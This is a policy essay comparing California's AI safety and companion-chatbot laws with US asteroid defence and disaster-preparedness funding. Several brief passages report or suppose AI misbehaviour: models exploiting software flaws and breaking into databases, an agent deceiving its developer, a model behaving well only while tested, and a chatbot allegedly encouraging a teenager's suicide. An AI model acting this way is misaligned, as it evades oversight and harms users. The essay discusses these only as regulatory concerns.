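A year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed two AI laws. SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, concerns catastrophes from frontier models, and no one has yet died in such a catastrophe. SB 243, which he signed on 13 October, concerns companion chatbots, which people talk to as a friend or a romantic partner. A mother whose son had died campaigned for it. SB 243 did not pass much more easily, though it should have if a lack of victims is what holds back catastrophe-specific rules. Legislators weakened both bills in similar ways, and on the day Newsom signed SB 243 he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter children's chatbot bill whose supporters cited the same deaths.

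### SB 243: the law with victims

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in 2024 after months of romantic conversations with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it. She also testified for the California bill at several hearings and held a press conference with its author, Senator Steve Padilla, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. In August 2025, news broke of a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged to kill himself, and Padilla wrote to every legislator about it. Neither family's claims had gone to trial when the legislature voted.

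The bill was fairly demanding at first. The version in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025) required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back. It also required regular outside audits and a reminder to every user, at least every three hours, that the chatbot was not human.

By September the bill no longer included the audits or the limit on rewards, and it required the three-hourly reminders only for users the operator knew were minors. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), an operator must still keep a protocol for stopping its chatbot from producing suicide content, refer users in danger to a crisis line, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. From July 2027 it must report each year to the state's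 Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

These cuts changed who supported SB 243. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics all withdrew their support shortly before the final vote, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The paediatricians feared that the law would make parents wrongly think their children were safe. Two industry groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, came to prefer SB 243 to AB 1064. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 243 throughout because it thought the bill regulated speech with vague standards. The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 and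 the Senate by 33 to 3.

### SB 53: the law without victims

SB 53 had no bereaved parents to testify for it, so its supporters relied on experts. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a working group to study how California should regulate frontier AI, and its June 2025 report became the basis of the new bill. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a critic of SB 1047. All three endorsed SB 53 in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, so he could hardly object to a bill based on his own experts' report.

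SB 53 also had a broad coalition. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists nearly 50 supporters, including AI safety groups, labour unions, the California Democratic Party and the University of California. Common Sense Media, a children's charity, also supported it, though the law is about catastrophe. SB 243 had three organisations on its final list of supporters. Anthropic backed SB 53, while the opponents included the state Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms".

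The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. The table compares the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), with the bill Newsom had vetoed.

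| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that take over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a duty of reasonable care | Developer publishes its own plan and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
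| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Cloud companies | Must identify their largest customers | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

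SB 53 kept a plan for a public computing cluster and protections for employees who report dangers. It added a requirement that companies regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Legislators removed or weakened some of the stronger provisions late in the process. In July 2025 an Assembly committee had added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an audit industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By the time of the same committee's September analysis, legislators had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also strengthened the bill in one way, by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

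### Why SB 53 could pass

The remaining requirements placed little burden on developers. The large ones had already promised to write and publish safety plans, and Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to make those promises law so that they all competed on equal terms. SB 53 also gave Anthropic much of what it had requested in its July 2024 letter about SB 1047, including 15 days to report an incident, but left out its proposal for courts to weigh a company's safety plan after a disaster. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that OpenAI's complaint about stifling innovation looked weaker once the audits were gone and only the largest companies were covered.

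The $1 million fine is small for the companies it targets, at 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Under SB 243, injured users can sue for themselves, and 1,000 of them with one violation each would cost an operator the same $1 million, before legal fees. This right to sue was the clearest advantage of having identifiable victims.

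SB 53 has some force, because a developer that breaks its own published plan breaks the law. But the developer chooses what to promise, and it can weaken the plan later as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

One reason Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 was that it covered only the most expensive models. He signed SB 53 even though it is just as narrow and the legislature conceded in its text that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks too, so coverage was probably not his main worry. The duties that SB 53 dropped and the working group's approval better explain why he signed it.

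### AB 1064: victims and a veto

AB 1064 would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, offering therapy without professional supervision, and putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety.

The bill's supporters had nearly everything that supporters of a catastrophe-specific rule lack. Common Sense Media (2025), which sponsored the bill, named three teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in AI, and said nearly 70 organisations supported it. At its press conference, a mother from Newsom's part of California described losing her 16-year-old daughter, though she blamed social media rather than a chatbot. The state's attorney general backed the bill, and Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had appeared with its author, Rebecca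 Bauer-Kahan, at an event calling for online protections for children.

The opponents argued that no developer could meet the standard. A general-purpose chatbot might give diet advice to a child with an undisclosed eating disorder, they said, so the only safe option would be to exclude everyone under 18. Newsom accepted this argument in his veto message, printed in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), and wrote that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". Bauer-Kahan answered that a company should make such a product safe by design before releasing it to children. The two sides disagreed about who should bear the risk while nobody knows how to guarantee a chatbot's behaviour. SB 1047 raised the same question about much larger harms.

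Industry groups lobbied hard against the bill. The Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, against about $94,000 for Common Sense Media, though these sums also cover other bills. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar campaign for the veto. The companies had many young users to lose, since three in four teenagers had used AI companions, by Common Sense Media's figures. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, noted that the governor's office had also helped with the last amendments to SB 243, which gave him a milder bill to sign.

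Newsom's four decisions fit a simple pattern:

| | Lighter duties | Stricter duties |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | SB 243: signed | AB 1064: vetoed |
| No identifiable victims | SB 53: signed | SB 1047: vetoed |

Both vetoed bills would have kept a product off the market because of what it might do, while both signed bills let companies carry on if they published something and followed a procedure. Four decisions by one governor cannot prove much, and it is easy to label a bill strict after its opponents have won, but Newsom's choices followed the cost to the industry and not the presence of victims. In the Assembly, SB 243 and SB 53 each received 59 votes in favour, with one vote against SB 243 and seven against SB 53 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

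Victims may matter more for what happens after a bill is defeated. Newsom promised a new children's bill for 2026 (Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025)). Supporters of AB 1064 turned to a ballot measure, which doesn't need the governor's signature, and pointed to polls showing support for chatbot rules across party lines, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. By July 2026, a follow-up to SB 243 had passed the state Senate 38 to 0 (the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026)).

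### How strong is the identifiable-victim effect?

People are more willing to help a particular person than an anonymous member of a group, a tendency psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect. In 2003 Deborah Small and George Loewenstein tested a very weak form of it. They gave each participant $10, took the money back from some by lot, and let the others share theirs with someone who had lost. A separate draw picked the recipient either before or after the participant decided how much to give. Participants learned nothing else about the recipient, yet they gave more when the draw had already happened. In a second experiment, donors gave more towards a house for a needy family when the charity had already chosen the family from a list.

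In a better-known 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate up to $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

Later studies suggest the effect is small. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. By a common rule of thumb, that is the difference between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent of people helping. The effect was larger for a single poor child shown in a photograph. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia study with about 1,000 participants and found no effect. The participants only imagined donating, which may have weakened the effect, but Maier's team also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found signs that journals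 had favoured positive results.

So the identifiable-victim effect is too weak and uncertain to explain why one law passes and another fails. It also concerns small donations by strangers, and Megan Garcia did much more than make the harm personal. She sued, spoke to the press and came to hearing after hearing. In Olson's terms, she was one of the rare members of a large group with a reason to take on the work of organising. Future victims of an AI catastrophe cannot do that work before it happens.

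### What people tell pollsters and what they vote on

Surveys find broad support for AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Because the question covered both, the result doesn't show whether respondents had catastrophes or data leaks in mind.

Concern about catastrophe in particular may be falling. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that the share worried about losing control of AI had dropped from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Differences between the surveys could explain part of the drop, since answers on this subject vary widely with small changes in wording. Even so, a sharp rise in concern would probably have shown up in a survey of that size.

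A trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 came closer to measuring what people would do. Researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the low score for extinction does not reflect general apathy. Whether Americans would respond the same way is unknown. In experiments with about 10,800 British and American participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that talk of extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

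Supporting a rule in a poll is easy, but voting on it means ranking it above prices, health care and everything else. Suppose that, of 1,000 voters, 800 favour a catastrophe-specific rule and 100 oppose it, for example because they work in the industry. If one supporter in 100 and one opponent in five would switch their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs the rule gains 8 votes and loses 20, and so has a reason to keep quiet despite eight-to-one support. Politicians therefore need to know how many people would change their vote, which few AI polls measure. In November 2026, data centres were the AI issue that most visibly changed votes.

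### New York, Illinois and the first year of SB 53

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed the path of the California bills. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for a repeat violation. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, was the candidate whom Leading the Future spent millions to defeat.

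Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, restored the audit requirement that California had dropped, again with no victims to speak for it. One likely reason it passed so easily is that developers already had to write and follow safety plans for California, so Illinois added only the cost of an audit.

All three laws also let a developer follow a federal standard in place of some state duties if the state judges the standard at least as strict, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. This option covers only incident reports in California and New York, but also covers safety plans and audits in Illinois. Mandatory transparency has attracted some support on the political right. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

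In the first year after SB 53 passed, evidence emerged against the Chamber of Progress's charge that the risks were hypothetical. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that AI models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They defend the law as a way of gathering the evidence that later rules will need, but want stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. They have inside knowledge of the law but are not neutral about it, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's working group and now works at Anthropic.

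Their worry about reporting follows from the law's wording. Under the final text, the theft of a model or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. The July draft had counted any theft of a model. If an AI agent broke into a government database and injured nobody, the incident would normally fall outside the final definition, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of reported incidents in January 2027. A short list could mean that little went wrong or that developers had no duty to report what did.

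## Asteroid defence: a rare risk that gets public money without recent deaths

Like the supporters of SB 53, people who want NASA to look for dangerous asteroids have no victims to point to. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* reported that there was no known verified case of an asteroid killing anyone. Yet the United States has paid for a search since the 1990s, and it now spends about $300 million a year on planetary defence, which covers finding asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth and working out how to deflect them. Congress gave NASA until the end of 2020 to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, but by April 2025 NASA had found about 45 per cent.

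### A risk that astronomers can count

Astronomers use craters on the Earth and the Moon, and the number of asteroids they can see, to estimate how often asteroids strike. *Coming Attractions* (Tyson, 1997) gives rates adapted from a NASA workshop's report. An object 30 metres across arrives about once a century, one of 100 metres once in 1,000 years, and one of two kilometres once in a million years.

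If an asteroid able to kill a billion people strikes once in a million years on average, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Astronomers can predict most asteroids' paths for about a century. If they find nine tenths of these large asteroids and none is on course to hit the Earth, the expected toll falls to 100 deaths a year without any deflection. Most of the value of a search comes from ruling asteroids out in this way.

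GiveWell, which evaluates charities, cites a 2003 NASA estimate of about 150 expected deaths a year worldwide from asteroids by 2008, and a 2010 estimate of 91. Boslough (2019) calls expected deaths a "flawed and confusing" measure that stands in for losses nobody can quantify, such as the collapse of institutions, but grants that it is fairly easy to estimate. There is no comparable estimate of expected deaths from AI.

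### From a comet on Jupiter to the 1998 goal

In 1993 the NASA scientist David Morrison told a House committee about a workshop's proposal to survey the sky for large asteroids. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, recalled "very little recognition or support" for the idea outside that committee. In July 1994, astronomers around the world watched through telescopes as fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. Congress asked NASA that year for a plan to find every near-Earth object over a kilometre across, according to the charter of a 2002 hearing published by SpaceRef. The comet harmed nobody, but it gave people a recent example, which Jonathan Wiener says rare catastrophes usually lack. It probably hastened a request that a few members of Congress already wanted to make.

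In response to the request, a working group of scientists proposed in 1995 that NASA find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across within ten years. They chose a kilometre because the impact of an asteroid that size would throw up enough dust to disturb the global climate. NASA had adopted the goal by the time Chapman (1998), in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, advised a House subcommittee on how to carry it out.

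The search was cheap. In 1998 NASA was spending $3 million a year on it, and astronomers had found about 7 per cent of an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 large objects, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*. By October 2002 they had found more than 600 and had cut their estimate of the total to about 1,000, which would put the 1998 share between 14 and 21 per cent. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) put the share found at about 85 per cent, so NASA narrowly missed its 2008 deadline for finding 90 per cent, though it passed that level later.

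### The 2005 law and its missed deadline

In 2004 Representative Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, introduced a bill to have NASA look for smaller asteroids too. It was named after George Brown, a California Democrat who had pressed the government on asteroids for years. NASA's head of space science, Edward Weiler, had told Congress in 2002 that such a goal was premature, and that the agency should leave any ground-based survey of smaller objects to others because its main work was space missions.

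The bill had no organised opponents. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) reports that the committee approved the bill by voice vote and that it imposed no costs on private companies. The bill authorised $20 million a year for two years. Congress passed a version that December as part of a larger NASA law. The text in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* sets a goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years and requires NASA to report on its progress, but it sets aside no money for the survey.

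NASA therefore had a much harder goal and almost the same budget. According to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), it spent less than $4 million a year on the search for most of the next five years, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. The existing telescopes could not find enough of the smaller, fainter objects, and the National Research Council reported little progress by 2010. The share of these objects found was 24 per cent in September 2014, about 40 per cent in January 2019 and 45 per cent in April 2025.

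### Where the money came from

Budgets grew sharply after 2010. In the table, the figures up to 2019 are Dreier's, and those for 2023 come from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The rest come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Planetary defence budget, $ million | Share for the DART and NEO Surveyor missions, $ million |
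|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 2010 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 2011 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 0 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 0 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 0 |
| 2015 | 40 | 0 |
| 2016 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 60 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 157 | 98 |
| 2023 | 135.5 | at least 90 |
| 2024 | 296.7 | 255.7 |
| 2026 (requested) | 304.2 | 266.3 |
| 2028 (projected) | 81.0 | 37.1 |

Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, points out that the case for the search was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005. He attributes the growth in funding to other interests. The Obama administration had cancelled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and wanted to send them to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find a suitable one. The second jump, to $40 million, came with a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. NASA cited these plans in its budget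 requests as reasons for more searching, which makes this part of his account convincing.

In February 2013 an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded some 23 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, many of them hit by flying glass. According to Dreier, the White House had already settled its request by then, so the explosion does not appear to have been the focusing event (a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda) behind the 2014 increase. The asteroid was also too small to be covered by the 2005 target, at about an eighth of the minimum width.

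The next increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft built to ram an asteroid. Congress began funding it before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier suspects Congress did so because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the project, had no other planetary mission lined up. He infers this from the timing, without direct evidence. In September 2022 DART hit a small asteroid called Dimorphos and changed its orbit around a larger one, the first demonstration that people could deflect an asteroid.

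### The 2025 alert and the new telescope

In late 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres across. The odds of an impact usually fall to zero within days of a discovery (The Space Review, 2025), but this time they rose. In January 2025 the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 per cent. At that level NASA's rules require the agency to alert the White House and Congress, and it also notified the United Nations. By the end of February, further observations had cut the risk to almost nothing.

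Funding for the search held up that year. The White House's 2026 request would have cut planetary science from $2.76 billion in 2024 to $1.89 billion, but it raised planetary defence slightly. Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $300 million, about $34 million more than the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The alert may have helped, but NASA was already committed to the telescope and had reached the expensive stage of building it.

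NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope, will look for asteroids by the heat they give off, so it can spot those that reflect little sunlight and some that approach from the direction of the Sun. Its history shows how Congress can order a safeguard and then underfund it. In August 2022 Congress told NASA to have the telescope ready by March 2026 "or the earliest practicable date". NASA expected to need $174.2 million for it in 2023 and received $90 million. In November 2022 NASA set a launch date of no later than June 2028. The estimated cost had risen from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, largely because the work was spread over more years.

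The telescope's sunshade was ready by October 2026 (NASA, 2026). A congressional committee's bill for 2027 includes $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule (American Geophysical Union [AGU], 2026). The telescope must find two thirds of the hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years, and NASA hopes it will find 90 per cent within 12. If it launches in 2028, meeting that goal would take until about 2040, 20 years after the deadline.

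### Why the search got any money at all

Planetary defence costs $300 million a year, less than a dollar per American, and no company has to pay for it. It belongs in the bottom right cell of Wilson's table, where costs and benefits are both spread widely and few people feel strongly either way. In a Pew survey, six in ten Americans called asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA, but NASA still missed the 2020 deadline.

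Some of the benefits were concentrated, though. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California manages NEO Surveyor, the defence company BAE Systems is building the spacecraft, and SpaceX has a launch contract worth about $100 million. Astronomers get telescopes and data. Olson expected small groups with large stakes like these to organise, and here they had reason to campaign for the safeguard.

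The Inspector General found that planetary defence had lost out on funding within NASA to exploration missions, such as the Mars rover Perseverance, partly because many researchers thought practical work less valuable. In May 2025 NASA's planetary defence office still had only one full-time civil servant. Researchers who benefit from a safeguard can help win money for it, but they may prefer to spend that money on something else.

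Boslough reports a colleague's half-joking remark that 95 per cent of the programme is foreign aid, because Americans are only 5 per cent of the world's population. In Olson's terms, the American share of the gain, F, is 0.05. At $10 million a life, a search that costs $4 million a year pays for itself from the American point of view if it prevents 0.4 American deaths a year, or eight worldwide. Eight is far below the estimates of 91 to 150 expected deaths.

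NEO Surveyor is harder to justify by its benefits to Americans alone. Suppose it prevented 40 expected deaths a year worldwide, a benefit worth $400 million. That would recover its $1.6 billion cost in four years, but counting only American deaths, it would take 80. Both periods would probably be longer, because astronomers have found many more asteroids since the 2010 estimate. The United States readily paid for the cheap search but put off the expensive one for more than a decade, much as one would expect from these figures.

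### Which of these features AI rules share

Some parts of AI safety could get money in the same way. Universities and testing organisations would gain from public spending on AI evaluation, much as astronomers gained from the asteroid search. SB 1047 was different because it would have imposed costs on developers, whereas the asteroid search imposed no such costs on any industry.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is also harder to estimate than that of an asteroid strike, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, whereas astronomers can count craters from past impacts. Astronomers have had to revise their numbers too. They once thought near-Earth asteroids reflected about 11 per cent of the light that hit them, then raised the figure to 14 per cent, which meant the asteroids were at least 10 per cent smaller than they had believed. But more observation steadily reduces that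 kind of error.

Asteroids do not react to telescopes, but people who want to misuse AI can work around safeguards. If astronomers check nine of ten equally dangerous asteroids and find that they will miss the Earth, they have removed nine tenths of the risk. If regulators make nine of ten AI models safe, a terrorist can use the tenth, and the risk may hardly fall. Safety tests might also do little to reduce the risk if a model behaved well only while being tested.

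This limits how far an AI law could copy the numerical target. The Inspector General praises the goal of finding 90 per cent of large asteroids by 2020 for having a measure, a target and a date. It contrasts this with NASA's aim of increasing contributions to international cooperation, which NASA could never be shown to have missed. The 2005 target carried no penalty, but it let auditors and campaigners say exactly how far behind NASA was, and in 2022 Congress used it to demand yearly reports until NASA reaches 90 per cent. Its effect on budgets is less clear, because Dreier traces much of the early growth to other causes.

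An AI law could set a target for the share of the largest models that outside evaluators test before release. The number of such models is easier to estimate than the number of undiscovered asteroids, because developers know what they have trained. But the target would measure how much testing takes place, which shows much less about the remaining danger than the share of asteroids found. The target would also need a budget. NASA nearly met the 1998 goal on time because existing telescopes could do most of the searching for a few million dollars a year, while the 2005 goal required a new telescope that Congress did not pay for.

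## Disaster preparedness in the United States and flood defence in the Netherlands

Few American voters noticed how long Congress took to fund a proper asteroid search. Floods and hurricanes, by contrast, strike somewhere in the country every year and leave survivors who can vote, yet the federal government still spends far more on recovery than on preparation. The Netherlands has had no deadly sea flood since 1953 but still funds flood defence every year.

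Part of the difference lies in how each country copes with politicians' short electoral horizons.

### What presidents gain from relief and from preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

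Healy and Malhotra tested whether a county moved towards the president's party when spending on relief or preparedness there rose. Their method removed the effects of each county's usual party loyalty and of national swings in each election. When relief went from $1 to $10 a person over three years, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. They found no gain from preparedness spending. Presidents send more relief to counties that already support them, which could have produced a false link, but the result took account of how each county had voted in the previous election.

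They then estimated that when preparedness spending over two presidential terms was 1 per cent higher, damage in the following term was 0.105 per cent lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this reduction was worth about $49 million. The extra spending came to $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented a little over $7 of damage within a single term. Flood defences outlast a term but wear out. After allowing for 6 per cent wear and 4 per cent interest a year, Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of damage in total.

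That figure is less certain than it looks when other people quote it, because its standard error is large enough that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $27. An additional dollar would also probably return less than the average one, since agencies tend to fund the most urgent projects first. But even $3 back on a dollar would be a good investment, and no president had an electoral reason to make it. Healy and Malhotra calculate that if voters had rewarded preparedness as they rewarded relief, an extra dollar of preparedness spending per person would have won the president's party about 0.22 points.

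### Why prevention earns so little credit

Disaster relief is easier to notice than prevention. A family whose house stayed dry because of a levee may never learn that it was in danger, while a family whose house was ruined knows what the government's cheque was worth. Timing makes this worse, because the storm that tests a levee may come several presidents after the one who paid for it.

Healy and Malhotra tried to tell the possible explanations apart. Voters ignored even projects that a president had started and finished within one term, so confusion over whom to thank is unlikely to be the main explanation. Spending in the last year before an election won no more votes than earlier spending, and big projects won no more than small ones. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals but not when it paid for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, and 99.6 per cent of preparedness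 money pays for something shared. The result looks a lot like the public goods problem, with voters in the place of Olson's group members.

I don't think these tests rule out short time horizons as a cause, because a levee finished in the third year of a term usually hasn't been through a flood by election day.

The tests show that voters don't favour late spending over early spending, but they can't show how voters would respond to a levee that had visibly held.

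The pattern also appears among French mayors. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied those who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster lowered a mayor's chances. Prevention plans reduced the harm to the town's budget, but voters did not reward the mayors who had them. Voters did reward lower debt, so a good plan might still help a mayor indirectly by reducing the town's borrowing.

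### Voters who have reason to be suspicious

Gailmard and Patty (2019) argue in *Preventing Prevention* that voters need not be foolish to re-elect politicians who neglect prevention. In their mathematical model, fully rational voters know that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, but re-elect them anyway and would punish one who spent more. The model gets this result by assuming that politicians know their own motives but voters don't know what those motives are.

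A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose that of 100 politicians, 70 are honest and 30 want to steer contracts to their friends. Prevention suits the crooked ones, because nobody can easily check whether a levee was worth its price until a flood comes. Suppose also that 24 of the crooked politicians propose a big prevention budget, but only 14 of the honest ones do. A voter who sees a big budget should then think it 63 per cent likely that a crooked politician proposed it. Honest politicians can work this out too, so they keep their budgets small, which makes a big one even more suspicious.

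A laboratory experiment with small stakes supports the idea that distrust matters. In *Who Do You Trust* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023), players acting as citizens could pay to prevent a simulated disaster, while a leader who knew the true cost could exaggerate it. When the rules let leaders profit from overpayment, citizens trusted them less and paid in less.

If voters overlook prevention, politicians need to publicise it, but if voters distrust it, publicity won't help much, and the funding needs rules that stop anyone from diverting it. In UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Talbot Andrews says she suspects people would trust a politician more if the plan already fixed where the money would go. She cites a mayor in a small Oklahoma town who, by her account, embezzled $4 million after asking for prevention funds without giving many details.

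### What people say when somebody asks them

Surveys show much more support for preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino treat this as limited support because it is slightly under half, but by their figures federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which implies that preparedness received only around 3 per cent.

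In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those participants gave preparedness about $5 million more than the others did. In the second, respondents considered a local dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, at a randomly assigned price of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support was about 63 on a 100-point scale at the highest price and only 5 points higher at the lowest. Most people liked the dam, and a sevenfold difference in price barely changed their support, which suggests that they were judging the idea of a dam more than its value for money.

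Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster supported preparedness no more than anyone else did. The result was the same whether the researchers measured exposure by respondents' own reports or by damage records for their counties. This counts against the hope that each new disaster will create a lasting group of voters who want prevention. Patient people were more supportive of preparedness.

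Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, go further and say that voters are not the problem. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief, including majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted the government, while 20 per cent would put relief first. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief.

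To check whether voters act on their stated support for disaster prevention, Gilens and colleagues looked up state referendums on the subject between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed 9 of the 11 (82 per cent) that legislatures had put on the ballot in general elections, against 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. One more defeat would have put prevention slightly behind. One of the measures, in California in 2006, raised $4.1 billion for flood control, mostly for levees in the Central Valley. Healy and Malhotra point out that it won 67 per cent of the vote in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect. But Hurricane Katrina had hit the year before, and concern about disasters can fade quickly. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents named levee repair as a top priority in late 2006, but only 2 per cent of voters did so by mid-2008.

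The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they put different questions to different evidence.

| Study | Evidence | Question it can answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | Real spending and real votes for president | Do voters reward preparedness, given what they happen to know about it? | No |
| Morvan and Paty | Re-election of French mayors | Do voters reward a prevention plan that worked? | No |
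| Bechtel and Mannino | An imaginary budget and an imaginary dam | What do people want once somebody has set out the choice? | Nearly half for preparedness |
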